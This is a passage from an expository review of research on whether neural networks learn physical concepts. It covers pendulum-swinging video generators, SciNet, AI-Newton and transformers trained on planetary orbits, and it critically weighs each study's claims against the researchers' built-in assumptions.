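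More recent generators can do better, at least after specialised training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six of them to show how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The training rewarded them only for matching simulated videos and included no penalty for breaking an equation of motion. One test used the fact that a pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one:

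$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the widest angle of the swing in radians, and $T_n$ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. The training videos barely showed this effect because few of the swings were wide, but five of the six generators reproduced it after receiving two seconds of a swing. Most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose timing did not depend on its width, so the generators were not just copying the timing.

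When the generators received only a still picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at an angle. A pendulum's future depends on its speed as well as its position, and a still picture doesn't show speed. Some failures on benchmarks that start from a single frame may therefore come from errors in the starting conditions, even if the generator has learned the law. Appearance was again a poor guide to physical accuracy, since Hunyuan's lamps looked closer to the real ones than Wan's but moved less accurately.

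The researchers also gave each generator the lamp's length as a number. When the number contradicted the picture, the generators followed the picture. For lamps shorter or longer than any in training, Wan, Hunyuan and one other generator always produced swings faster or slower than any in the training clips. A generator that imitated the nearest training clip would have stayed within the training range.

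These results come closer to showing a shared concept than a benchmark score does, because the generators applied the same regularity to new lengths, objects and scenes. But Li, Wang and colleagues changed only the generators' inputs, not their internal activity, so we don't know whether anything inside them corresponds to length or gravity. The success did not extend to impacts. When a version of Wan learned to show a block rocking on the floor, the block lost less than a third as much speed on impact as it should have. V-JEPA was also weak on collisions.

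### Whether world models converge

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Platonic hypothesis also holds for models that predict what a camera will see after a given action, such as pushing a block. Each model combined an existing image model, which they left unchanged, with a predictor that they trained on one of five simulated tasks. For the image models, they used three types of transformer (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and ResNet, which has an older design.

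The researchers measured neighbour overlap between each predictor and a reference predictor built on DINOv2, which had planned best overall. The overlap rose in most tasks for the predictors built on SigLIP and MAE, but stayed low for ResNet. Early in training, the predictors usually overlapped less than the image models did, and then the overlap often recovered, so they did not simply inherit their agreement from the image models. Further training did not raise the overlap steadily.

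They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only small networks to connect them, and tested whether the combination could still plan. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts in two navigation tasks.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
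| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

In the maze, every combination worked fairly well, so the halves must have had usable information in common. In the wall task, combinations that began with MAE almost always failed. The researchers attribute this to MAE's weaker planning, but the intact MAE model succeeded more than half the time, so its first half must have carried useful information that the other predictors could not use.

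ResNet's low overlap may come from a design that leads to a different representation, in which case the agreement among the others comes partly from how they are built. Or ResNet may just be a worse model. It planned worst in four of the five tasks, and the Platonic hypothesis predicts convergence only among capable models. The predictors also shared one design and learned from the same simulations, which makes agreement more likely. A stronger test would compare predictors of different designs that plan equally well.

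## Which physical concepts networks find in raw measurements

The quantities video models represent are hard to compare with those in a physics textbook because a model may spread a single quantity across thousands of numbers. Some researchers have therefore built systems that must summarise measurements in a few numbers or short formulas. These systems take no text or captions as input, but people still decide what to measure and what counts as a good summary.

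### Angles centred on the Sun

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2020), Iten, Metger and colleagues describe SciNet, a network they first presented in 2018 and modelled on the way a physicist works. An encoder turns a set of observations into a few numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to answer a question, such as where a pendulum will be in eight seconds. The decoder never receives the observations, so everything it needs from them has to pass through this bottleneck of a few numbers. A penalty during training also pushes the numbers to vary independently of one another.

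In one test, SciNet received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum and could store three numbers. One number came to track the damping, another came to track the spring constant that sets the pendulum's frequency, and the third stayed almost constant. The researchers judged the match by plotting each stored number against the textbook quantity.

The simulation made this match likely, because only the damping and the spring constant varied between examples, and they varied independently. Every pendulum had a mass of one kilogram, so the network could predict the motion without representing mass. The plot also can't show exactly which quantity SciNet stored. Over the simulated range, the frequency rises almost linearly with the spring constant, so storing either would produce nearly the same plot.

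In another test, a free particle hit a particle on a rotating rod, and SciNet could store only one number. It stored the total angular momentum, which the collision does not change. With masses of one kilogram and a rod one metre long, the rod's angular speed after the collision is

$$\omega' = (\omega - v) + v'$$

where $\omega$ is its angular speed before the collision, and $v$ and $v'$ are the free particle's sideways velocity before and after. The question told the decoder how the free particle moved afterwards, and therefore $v'$. All it still needed was $\omega - v$, which is the total angular momentum in these units. Any network that solved the task with one stored number had to store some version of this quantity.

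SciNet's best-known result concerns the solar system. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and had to predict both directions for each of the following weeks. It could store two numbers, and the researchers allowed them to change in only one way:

$$r(t_{i+1}) = r(t_i) + b$$

Here $r(t_i)$ is the pair of stored numbers in week $i$, and $b$ is a pair of constants the network learned in training. Each stored number therefore had to change by a fixed amount every week. The table shows which angles change this way if both planets move in circles at constant speed, as they did in the simulation.

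| Angle, measured against the stars | Change per week |
|---|---|
| Sun seen from Earth | +6.9° |
| Mars seen from Earth | Between about +5° and −2.5° |
| Earth seen from the Sun | +6.9° |
| Mars seen from the Sun | +3.7° |

The angle of Mars as seen from Earth breaks the rule because Mars appears to move backwards whenever Earth overtakes it. SciNet instead stored two combinations of the planets' angles as seen from the Sun. The typical error in its predictions was below 0.4 per cent of a full turn. Iten and colleagues compare this with Nicolaus Copernicus's sixteenth-century conclusion that the Sun is at the centre.

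The comparison goes too far, because the stored angles don't show which body is at rest. The same two angles describe the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system equally well, in which the Sun circles the Earth and Mars circles the Sun. The Sun's direction from Earth is always opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun, so it already obeyed the rule. SciNet had to find only the direction of Mars from the Sun.

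The result also depends on the circular orbits. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, and the planet's direction from the Sun changes about 45 per cent faster at its closest point than at its farthest. With precise real data, a network limited to constant steps would have to store something other than this direction, such as the fraction of the Martian year that has passed.

### Variables that matched nothing

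*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that starts from video instead of angles. The system estimates how many variables it needs to describe an object's motion, then proposes a set. Each colour frame of a swinging pendulum contains 49,152 numbers, but the textbook description uses only two variables, the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity.

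The system's first network learns to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a vector that is much shorter than the frames but still longer than necessary. An algorithm then counts neighbouring vectors to estimate how many dimensions the vectors actually fill. Doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours if the vectors lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by sixteen if they fill four dimensions. A second network then compresses the vectors into the estimated number of variables, which Chen and colleagues call neural state variables.

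The table compares some of Chen and colleagues' estimates with the textbook numbers.

| System | Source of the video | Textbook | Estimate | Nearest whole number | Nearest even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Simulation | 2 | 2.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | Simulation | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Camera | 4 | 4.71 | 5 | 4 |
| Swing stick (two pivoted rods) | Camera | 4 | 4.89 | 5 | 4 |
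| Elastic double pendulum | Simulation | 6 | 5.34 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have given the wrong answer, five, for each of the last three systems. Three of the five correct answers therefore depend on knowledge of mechanics, although they describe the method as free of prior physical knowledge.

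The variables were harder to interpret. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that two of the double pendulum's four variables loosely matched the angles of its arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. The university announced this as the discovery of "alternative physics". Hod Lipson, who directed the laboratory, suggested that some phenomena may seem complex only because people describe them with the wrong variables.

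The program may instead have found the usual information in a mixed form. Suppose it stores a pendulum's angle plus its velocity as one variable, and the angle minus the velocity as the other. Neither variable is a textbook quantity, but together they determine the angle and the velocity. Chen and colleagues' own test supports this explanation. A small network given all four variables the program found for the double pendulum could estimate each arm's angle to within about 10 degrees, and its velocity less accurately. The training didn't favour any particular mixture, so it isn't surprising that each restart gave a different one.

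The variables therefore aren't a different theory of the pendulum, but they show that a network can predict accurately from a small number of variables that are not the textbook ones.

In a later version of the system, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a requirement that the variables change smoothly from frame to frame. They also made the variables spread out, because otherwise the network can satisfy the first requirement by squeezing all its values together. A second network then learned the rate at which the variables change at every point:

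$$\frac{dV}{dt} = F(V)$$

The researchers could now look for states where $F(V) = 0$, meaning that nothing changes. For the pendulum, such a state corresponds to hanging straight down. They could also estimate how quickly the pendulum swings when it starts close to that state.

Resting states and the frequencies of small swings are a better basis for comparing a machine's description with a textbook's, because they are the same in any smooth set of variables. The two descriptions can therefore match even if the machine hasn't found the angle itself. Huang and colleagues treat such results as a starting point that scientists still have to verify. They also needed only three variables to describe a fluid flowing past a cylinder, a number that a method that rounds to even numbers could not have given.

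### Concepts with names

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name that writes its concepts as formulas, so nobody has to guess what they mean. The system works mainly by symbolic regression and uses a neural network only to help select which concepts to combine. Its data came from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, with random measurement errors added.

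In each trial, the program picks an experiment and a few existing concepts, and searches for a combination of them that stays constant or equals zero. It saves any constant quantity it finds as a new concept. If a law that worked elsewhere fails in the current experiment, the program tries to repair it by adding a simple term. For example, it found that the total kinetic energy of colliding balls stays constant. That law fails when a spring is involved, so the program added a term for the energy stored in the spring, and later terms for gravity, and arrived at the conservation of energy.

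On average, a run of up to 1,200 trials produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. The laws included Newton's second law and the law of gravitation, which the researchers recognised by comparing the formulas with the standard ones. Some formulas differed from the standard ones by a factor of two, which is only a matter of convention.

Fang and colleagues say that the program had no prior physical knowledge beyond basic measurements. But the language in which it wrote its formulas already contained much of what a mechanics textbook needs:

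| Built into the language | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| Kinds of object, such as balls and springs | Laws that hold "for every ball" |
| Position, distance, spring length and time | The starting point for all other concepts |
| Arithmetic, whole-number powers and rates of change | Velocity, acceleration and kinetic energy |
| The rate at which a quantity changes with position | Force, as the slope of potential energy |
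| Fixed properties of an object, measured in a chosen experiment | Mass and the stiffness of a spring |
| Sums over all objects of one kind | Total energy and total momentum |
| Laws stating that a quantity is constant or zero | Conservation laws and Newton's second law |

The language only partly determined the results. It allows the cube of a velocity as easily as the square, so the program had to learn from the data that the conserved quantity contains the square. The order of discovery varied from run to run, and the program still found the main laws after the researchers removed some experiments at random. But it started with the ideas that an object has a fixed property which matters in every experiment and that some total might stay the same. Those ideas are a large part of what makes mass and energy useful concepts.

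The simulation also limits the program's result on mass. The program can define a ball's gravitational mass by how far the ball stretches a hanging spring, and its inertial mass by how fast it oscillates on a spring. It found that the two are numerically equal. This equality is an experimental finding that physicists have tested with great care, but it is built into a simulation of Newtonian mechanics.

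### Two descriptions of a mass on a spring

Physicists can describe the same motion with different concepts. For example, Newton's description of a one-kilogram mass on a spring uses force. If the spring pulls the mass back with one newton per metre of stretch, the force at a stretch $x$ is $-x$, so the acceleration is also $-x$.

The Lagrangian description starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the Hamiltonian description from their sum:

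$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 \qquad\qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

Here $v$ is the velocity and $p$ the momentum, which are numerically equal for a mass of one kilogram. Each description has its own rule for deriving the motion:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \qquad\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

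If the spring is stretched by 0.5 metres and the mass moves at 2 metres per second, $L$ is 1.875 joules and $H$ is 2.125 joules. Both rules give an acceleration of −0.5 metres per second squared, the same as Newton's. As the mass swings, $L$ changes but $H$ stays constant.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether networks learn a Lagrangian or a Hamiltonian description when they are free to use either. Earlier networks of this type had one of the two rules built in. Each network in this study received simulated positions and velocities and had to predict accelerations. For each physical system, it learned a function $S$ that assigns a single number to every combination of position and velocity, as $L$ and $H$ do. A fixed layer then computed 172 candidate terms, mostly from the rates at which $S$ changes, and a final layer shared by all the systems learned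 how much weight to give each term. The networks differed only in their random starting values.

Even for the mass on a spring, one network's theory gave significant weight to 42 terms, although the single term $-x$ would have been enough. Many of the 42 were nearly proportional to one another, so they were effectively the same calculation written in different ways.

The researchers then trained 50 networks on each of four systems separately. The weights differed widely, but the main pattern of variation in the weighted terms was strongly correlated across most networks, so they concluded that the networks agree. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they also report that this pattern mostly follows the true acceleration, and any networks that predict the acceleration correctly will agree on it. Making the same predictions is the weakest sense of sharing a concept.

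The networks began to differ when they had to fit several systems with one shared final layer. The researchers added a pendulum, a one-dimensional gravitational orbit, an oscillator that obeys special relativity and two invented systems, one after another. Some networks that had fitted the spring failed at the pendulum, others at gravity or at relativity. A few failed at an easy system and recovered after a harder one was added. The starting system also affected which terms the networks used. Those that began with the spring continued to rely on terms containing $x$, while those that began with harder systems relied more on other terms.

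To classify a theory, Fu, Liu and Tegmark fitted $S$ with a combination of kinetic and potential energy. They called the theory Hamiltonian if the two terms had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. When trained on only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks were Hamiltonian, but most switched to Lagrangian as the harder systems were added. Many of the learned functions lay close to the border between the two, so the division is less clear than the sign test suggests.

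A second test measured how well a network's terms could reproduce those of each description. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The results for the relativistic oscillator barely distinguish between the two descriptions, but those for the other systems support the Lagrangian one. Fu, Liu and Tegmark take this as a sign that the Lagrangian description is the only accurate theory their networks could express.

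The researchers concede that the switch is not very surprising, because the networks received velocities, which suit the Lagrangian description, while the Hamiltonian one requires momenta. In relativity, momentum is no longer proportional to velocity. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a network that used velocity in place of momentum in Hamilton's rule would predict almost twice the true acceleration. The inputs therefore ruled out an accurate Hamiltonian theory of the harder systems. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers report that the switch began with the gravitational orbit, where velocity and momentum still coincide.

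### Whether the researchers supplied the answer

Several of these results depended on what the researchers built in, which suggests that the systems did not rediscover physics independently. SciNet's angles depended on the rule of constant steps, AI-Newton's laws on a language suited to mechanics, and the switch to Lagrangian theories at least partly on the use of velocities. The Columbia system had fewer such requirements, and most of its variables were not the textbook ones.

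Iten and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that people have to choose what makes a representation good, because the physical system doesn't determine it. They defend their choice as a general one, since physicists usually prefer variables that change in a simple way, and SciNet had to work out which variables those were using only angles seen from Earth. They answer the worry that simulated data contain the theory that produced them by arguing that experiments could have supplied the same data, since the theories are well tested in these conditions.

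Both replies have some merit. The rule of constant steps does not mention the Sun, and if Mars had circled the Earth at a constant speed, the same rule would have allowed SciNet to keep the angle seen from Earth. The result depended on both the movements of the planets and the preference for steady change. A simulation doesn't supply concepts such as force or energy either, because Newton's equations and Lagrange's generate exactly the same positions. But it does determine which quantities vary and which stay fixed, which made some of SciNet's results almost inevitable.

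The defence leaves open whether a learner with different preferences would arrive at the same concepts. Iten and colleagues themselves started from the suspicion that physicists' theories owe as much to earlier theories as to the data. Researchers could test this by keeping the measurements fixed and changing the preferences, for instance by training SciNet on the same angles with different rules for how its learned variables change over time. Fu, Liu and Tegmark suggest a similar experiment, in which the networks would learn their own coordinates instead of receiving positions and velocities. If the networks still settled on the Lagrangian description, the choice of inputs could no longer explain the result.

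## Why a network that predicts orbits may not have learned gravity

Unlike SciNet and AI-Newton, a large network that only predicts a planet's next position doesn't have to find a compact description, and it might predict accurately without any concept of force. Similarly, Johannes Kepler worked out the paths of the planets from observations in the early seventeenth century, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

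### A path and a force

According to Kepler, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. The planet's distance from the Sun is

$$r = \frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\theta}$$

where $a$ is half the ellipse's length, $e$ measures how elongated it is, and $\theta$ is the planet's angle around the Sun, counted from its closest approach. Another of Kepler's laws determines how fast the planet moves at each point. An astronomer who has fitted an ellipse to enough past positions can predict later ones by continuing along it.

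Newton's law of gravitation gives the force with which the Sun and a planet attract each other:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $G$ is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, so the planet's next position follows approximately from the last two:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\vec{r}_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

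$\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the Sun, $M$ is the Sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the Sun. Let $GM$ be 1 and $\Delta t$ be 0.2, and suppose a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

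A network could predict the path of one planet orbiting a much heavier star by fitting an ellipse, without learning Newton's law of gravity. Newton's law also accounts for tides, falling stones and the way planets pull each other off their ellipses, so a network that had learned it should be able to use it on new problems.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 observations. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million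 parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

The network's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and for predictions a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

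Predicting the training data did not require a concept of force. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every path was an exact ellipse, and the researchers computed the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that had learned to apply this equation could have predicted every position.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues adapted the network to many small new tasks and looked at how it generalised from a few examples, instead of reading a quantity from its activity. If the network's inductive bias matches Newton's theory, it should generalise using Newton's quantities.

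A world model, in their definition, is a function $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. For a star and one planet in Newton's theory, the state has six entries: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. A task fits the world model if its correct answers depend only on the state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Create a dataset $D$ of 100 examples, in which each answer is a simple function of the state.
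2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on $D$, meaning train it a little further. Call the resulting predictor $\hat{m}_D$.
3. Record its predictions for a fixed set of other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different datasets.
5. For each pair of orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, measure how well the prediction for one can be worked out from the prediction for the other.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{I}(x_i,x_j) = -\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x_i)),\,\hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

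where $\mathbb{E}_D$ averages over the datasets, $\ell$ measures error, and $h$ is any adjustment that the set $\mathcal{H}$ allows. The orbit test allowed no adjustment and used squared error, so the score is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. Suppose three fine-tuned copies predict 2, 5 and 1 for orbit A, 2, 4 and 1 for orbit B, and 4, 1 and 3 for orbit C. A and B then score −0.33, while A and C score −8. The network treats A and B as similar and C as different.

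The researchers computed the same score, $I^*$, for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network's inductive bias towards the world model is

$$\text{IB}(\underline{s},\overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}(X_i,X_j)\;\big|\;\underline{s}\le I^*(X_i,X_j)\le\overline{s}\big]$$

The test groups together pairs of orbits that the oracle treats as about equally similar, then compares the oracle's similarity score with the network's average score for each group. If the network generalises as the oracle does, the two scores match for every group.

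The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. The second error is a problem even for the idea that the transformer learned Kepler's method, because orbits with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities usually follow nearly the same ellipse.

### The formulas it produced

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force for 1 per cent of the observations. Its predictions were poor. An oracle given the true state did well with the same number of examples by averaging the two most similar labelled cases.

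The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the strength of the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
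| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not even contain the distance. For the oracle, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy, but the formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each galaxy was a random sample of 1,000 predictions by one fine-tuned network, all from the same test set. If no short formula describes those predictions, the search will fit chance patterns in each sample, and it will use sines and cosines because the researchers included them in its list of functions. The table shows that the transformer had no simple law of force, but it doesn't show that the transformer had a separate, complicated law for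 each of the five galaxies.

The comparison with the oracle was also uneven, because the oracle received the planets' masses and the transformer did not. The transformer could not work out a planet's mass from the positions, since mass has almost no effect on a planet's path. Yet the force is proportional to the mass, which varied between planets by a factor of up to 10,000. The researchers did give the transformer two correct forces from each test system, which is enough to determine the missing constant.

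Other results are harder to explain away. The transformer also could not reliably predict the force vectors, even though their direction depends only on the positions of the planet and the star. In another test, two bodies of comparable mass orbited each other, so both masses affected their motion, but the search still returned a wrong formula, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

A test with the board game Othello suggests what such networks may learn instead. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict which moves could come next. A network trained to predict orbits may likewise retain only what it needs to predict them.

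### Language models given the same problem

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contains Newton's law many times. For each of five solar systems, the models received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt mentioned that the planet was orbiting a sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although symbolic regression gave simpler formulas for them than it had for the transformer's. The test was small, and it mainly shows that a model can learn a law from text and still fail to recognise a case of it in a list of numbers.

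*Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes an informal trial in which Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the Sun and Mars, disguised as readings from an electronic circuit. After more than an hour, the model had considered adding two circular motions together, which amounts to a planet circling a Sun, but it never arrived at ellipses. This was a single attempt, and the false label may have misled the model.

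### Three conditions for learning a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to how it received positions and how much of the past it could use. The paper proposes three conditions for learning Newton's theory.

Spatial smoothness means that nearby positions have similar representations. Tokens don't guarantee this, because each bin starts with its own random vector. Neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn their order. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the token vectors of Vafa and colleagues' finished transformer, and it explained only about 86 per cent of the variation in the bins' true positions. In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share followed

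$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where $R^2$ is the explained share, $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share 2.5 times as large, unless the network also gets about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot compute distances, let alone forces. But they probed only the vectors at the transformer's input. Since the transformer predicted positions so accurately, its later layers must have recovered much of the missing spatial order in some form.

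The bins also hide the force from any method that compares neighbouring positions. Each bin is about two million kilometres wide. In one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth from a straight path by about the same distance, and it shifts a planet at Neptune's distance only about 1/900 as far.

A network can avoid bins by receiving the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but then small errors build up from step to step until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues gave the network spatial stability, the ability to recover from such errors, by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted better than networks that used tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

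These two changes did not produce a Newtonian network. Doing so required temporal locality, which means relying only on the recent past. Liu and colleagues varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use, and trained linear probes to read out Newtonian and Keplerian quantities. The Newtonian quantities were the force and its components, and the Keplerian ones were the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained.

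| Positions the network can use | Force (Newton) | Shape of the orbit (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model, while a long context produces a Keplerian one. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. The long context also gave more accurate predictions, apparently because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

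The results with two positions are less surprising given that every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. A network that predicts well from two positions has to compute that acceleration or something equivalent. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by a factor of ten, and the mass can't be determined from two positions, so the same remedy would need changes to work on their data. Liu and colleagues also didn't alter the network's internal representation of the force to check whether the predicted path changed with it.

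### Other ways to bring in physics

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later tested whether other changes help when the network still uses 7,000 bins and a long context. They gave a transformer each planet's position relative to its star and also trained it to predict how its internal representation of a body would change from one moment to the next. They then fine-tuned it on 25 correct forces per orbit. The average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions rose from 0.337 for a plain transformer to 0.544, where 1 would be perfect. This is equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees instead of 70. The improvement is partial, and it comes from a single training run of each model.

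Christou and colleagues also found that a network's predictions can become more accurate without becoming more physically realistic. When they added a component that uses the distances and relative motions between bodies, the average squared error in position fell by more than two-thirds. But the predicted planets' angular momentum, which stays constant on real orbits, varied more than before.

### Whether the conditions gave the answer away

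A sceptic could say that Liu and colleagues chose their conditions already knowing the answer. They limited the context to two positions because Newton's equation needs two. They also knew to probe for force, and they acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. A researcher who had never heard of Newton would have had no reason to choose the short context, since the long one predicted better.

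The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* defends the three conditions as simple and general. It argues that they specify little about the law the network has to learn, but that "without them, it is impossible to learn". The defence is convincing for smoothness and stability, which would also suit a model of the weather. None of the three conditions refers to gravity or an inverse square, and together they assume much less than an earlier system by Lemos and colleagues, cited by Vafa and colleagues, which recovered the law of gravitation with Newton's laws of motion built in.

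The argument is less convincing for temporal locality. A preference for the recent past would be generic, but a strict limit of two positions is a fact about mechanics. The word "impossible" is also too strong, because the experiments cover only a few designs. Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* suggests that training on more varied tasks could also lead to Newton's theory.

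### Two theories from the same data

Liu argues that world models are not unique. People can predict where a thrown ball will land by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. Liu adds that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed a different physics, and that an AI system may already have done so.

The experiments support the first claim better than the second. Networks trained on the same kind of orbits represented either the force or the ellipse more accurately, depending on how much of the past they could use. Whether a network agreed with Newton therefore depended partly on its design and not only on the data. But Newton's and Kepler's theories are both human ones, and the researchers probed only for quantities from those two, so they would have missed a third description. Liu and colleagues also probed for Kepler's quantities only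 in their own networks, so it remains unknown whether the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained had learned Kepler's method or a collection of shortcuts.

Outside these simulations, Newton's theory works in some cases where Kepler's fails. When planets pull strongly on one another, for example, their paths are no longer ellipses, so Kepler's method breaks down. Huh and colleagues would expect a wider range of tasks to rule out the narrower theory. Researchers could test this by training a network on systems of several heavy planets, with a long context rather than one restricted to the recent past, and checking whether it uses forces to generalise.

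## Whether models of atoms and molecules share a representation of matter

The transformer trained on orbits had to infer forces, if it used them at all. People train models of atoms directly on energies and forces, so these models don't have to infer the concept of energy. They may still differ in how they represent atoms internally when they compute energy from positions. Two studies from December 2025 reached apparently opposite results for some of the same models.

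### Energies and their slopes

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the types and positions of a group of atoms and returns their potential energy. The slopes of this function give the forces:

$$\vec{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \vec{r}_i}$$

Here $\vec{r}_i$ is the position of atom $i$. In an invented example, the energy of two bonded atoms is $2(r-1)^2$ electronvolts, where $r$ is the distance between them in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). At 1.1 ångströms, the energy is 0.02 electronvolts and increases with distance at a rate of 0.4 electronvolts per ångström, so a force of that size pulls the atoms together. A simulation uses such forces to move every atom a tiny step, then computes the forces again.

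For decades, experts wrote these functions by hand for particular kinds of material. Neural networks now learn them from quantum-mechanical calculations, and the broadest ones cover many kinds of chemistry with little or no adaptation, as Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*. The calculations mostly use density functional theory, which replaces the problem of many interacting electrons with a simpler one about their density. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in this theory, so physicists use approximations such as PBE and r2SCAN.

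### Agreement among 59 models

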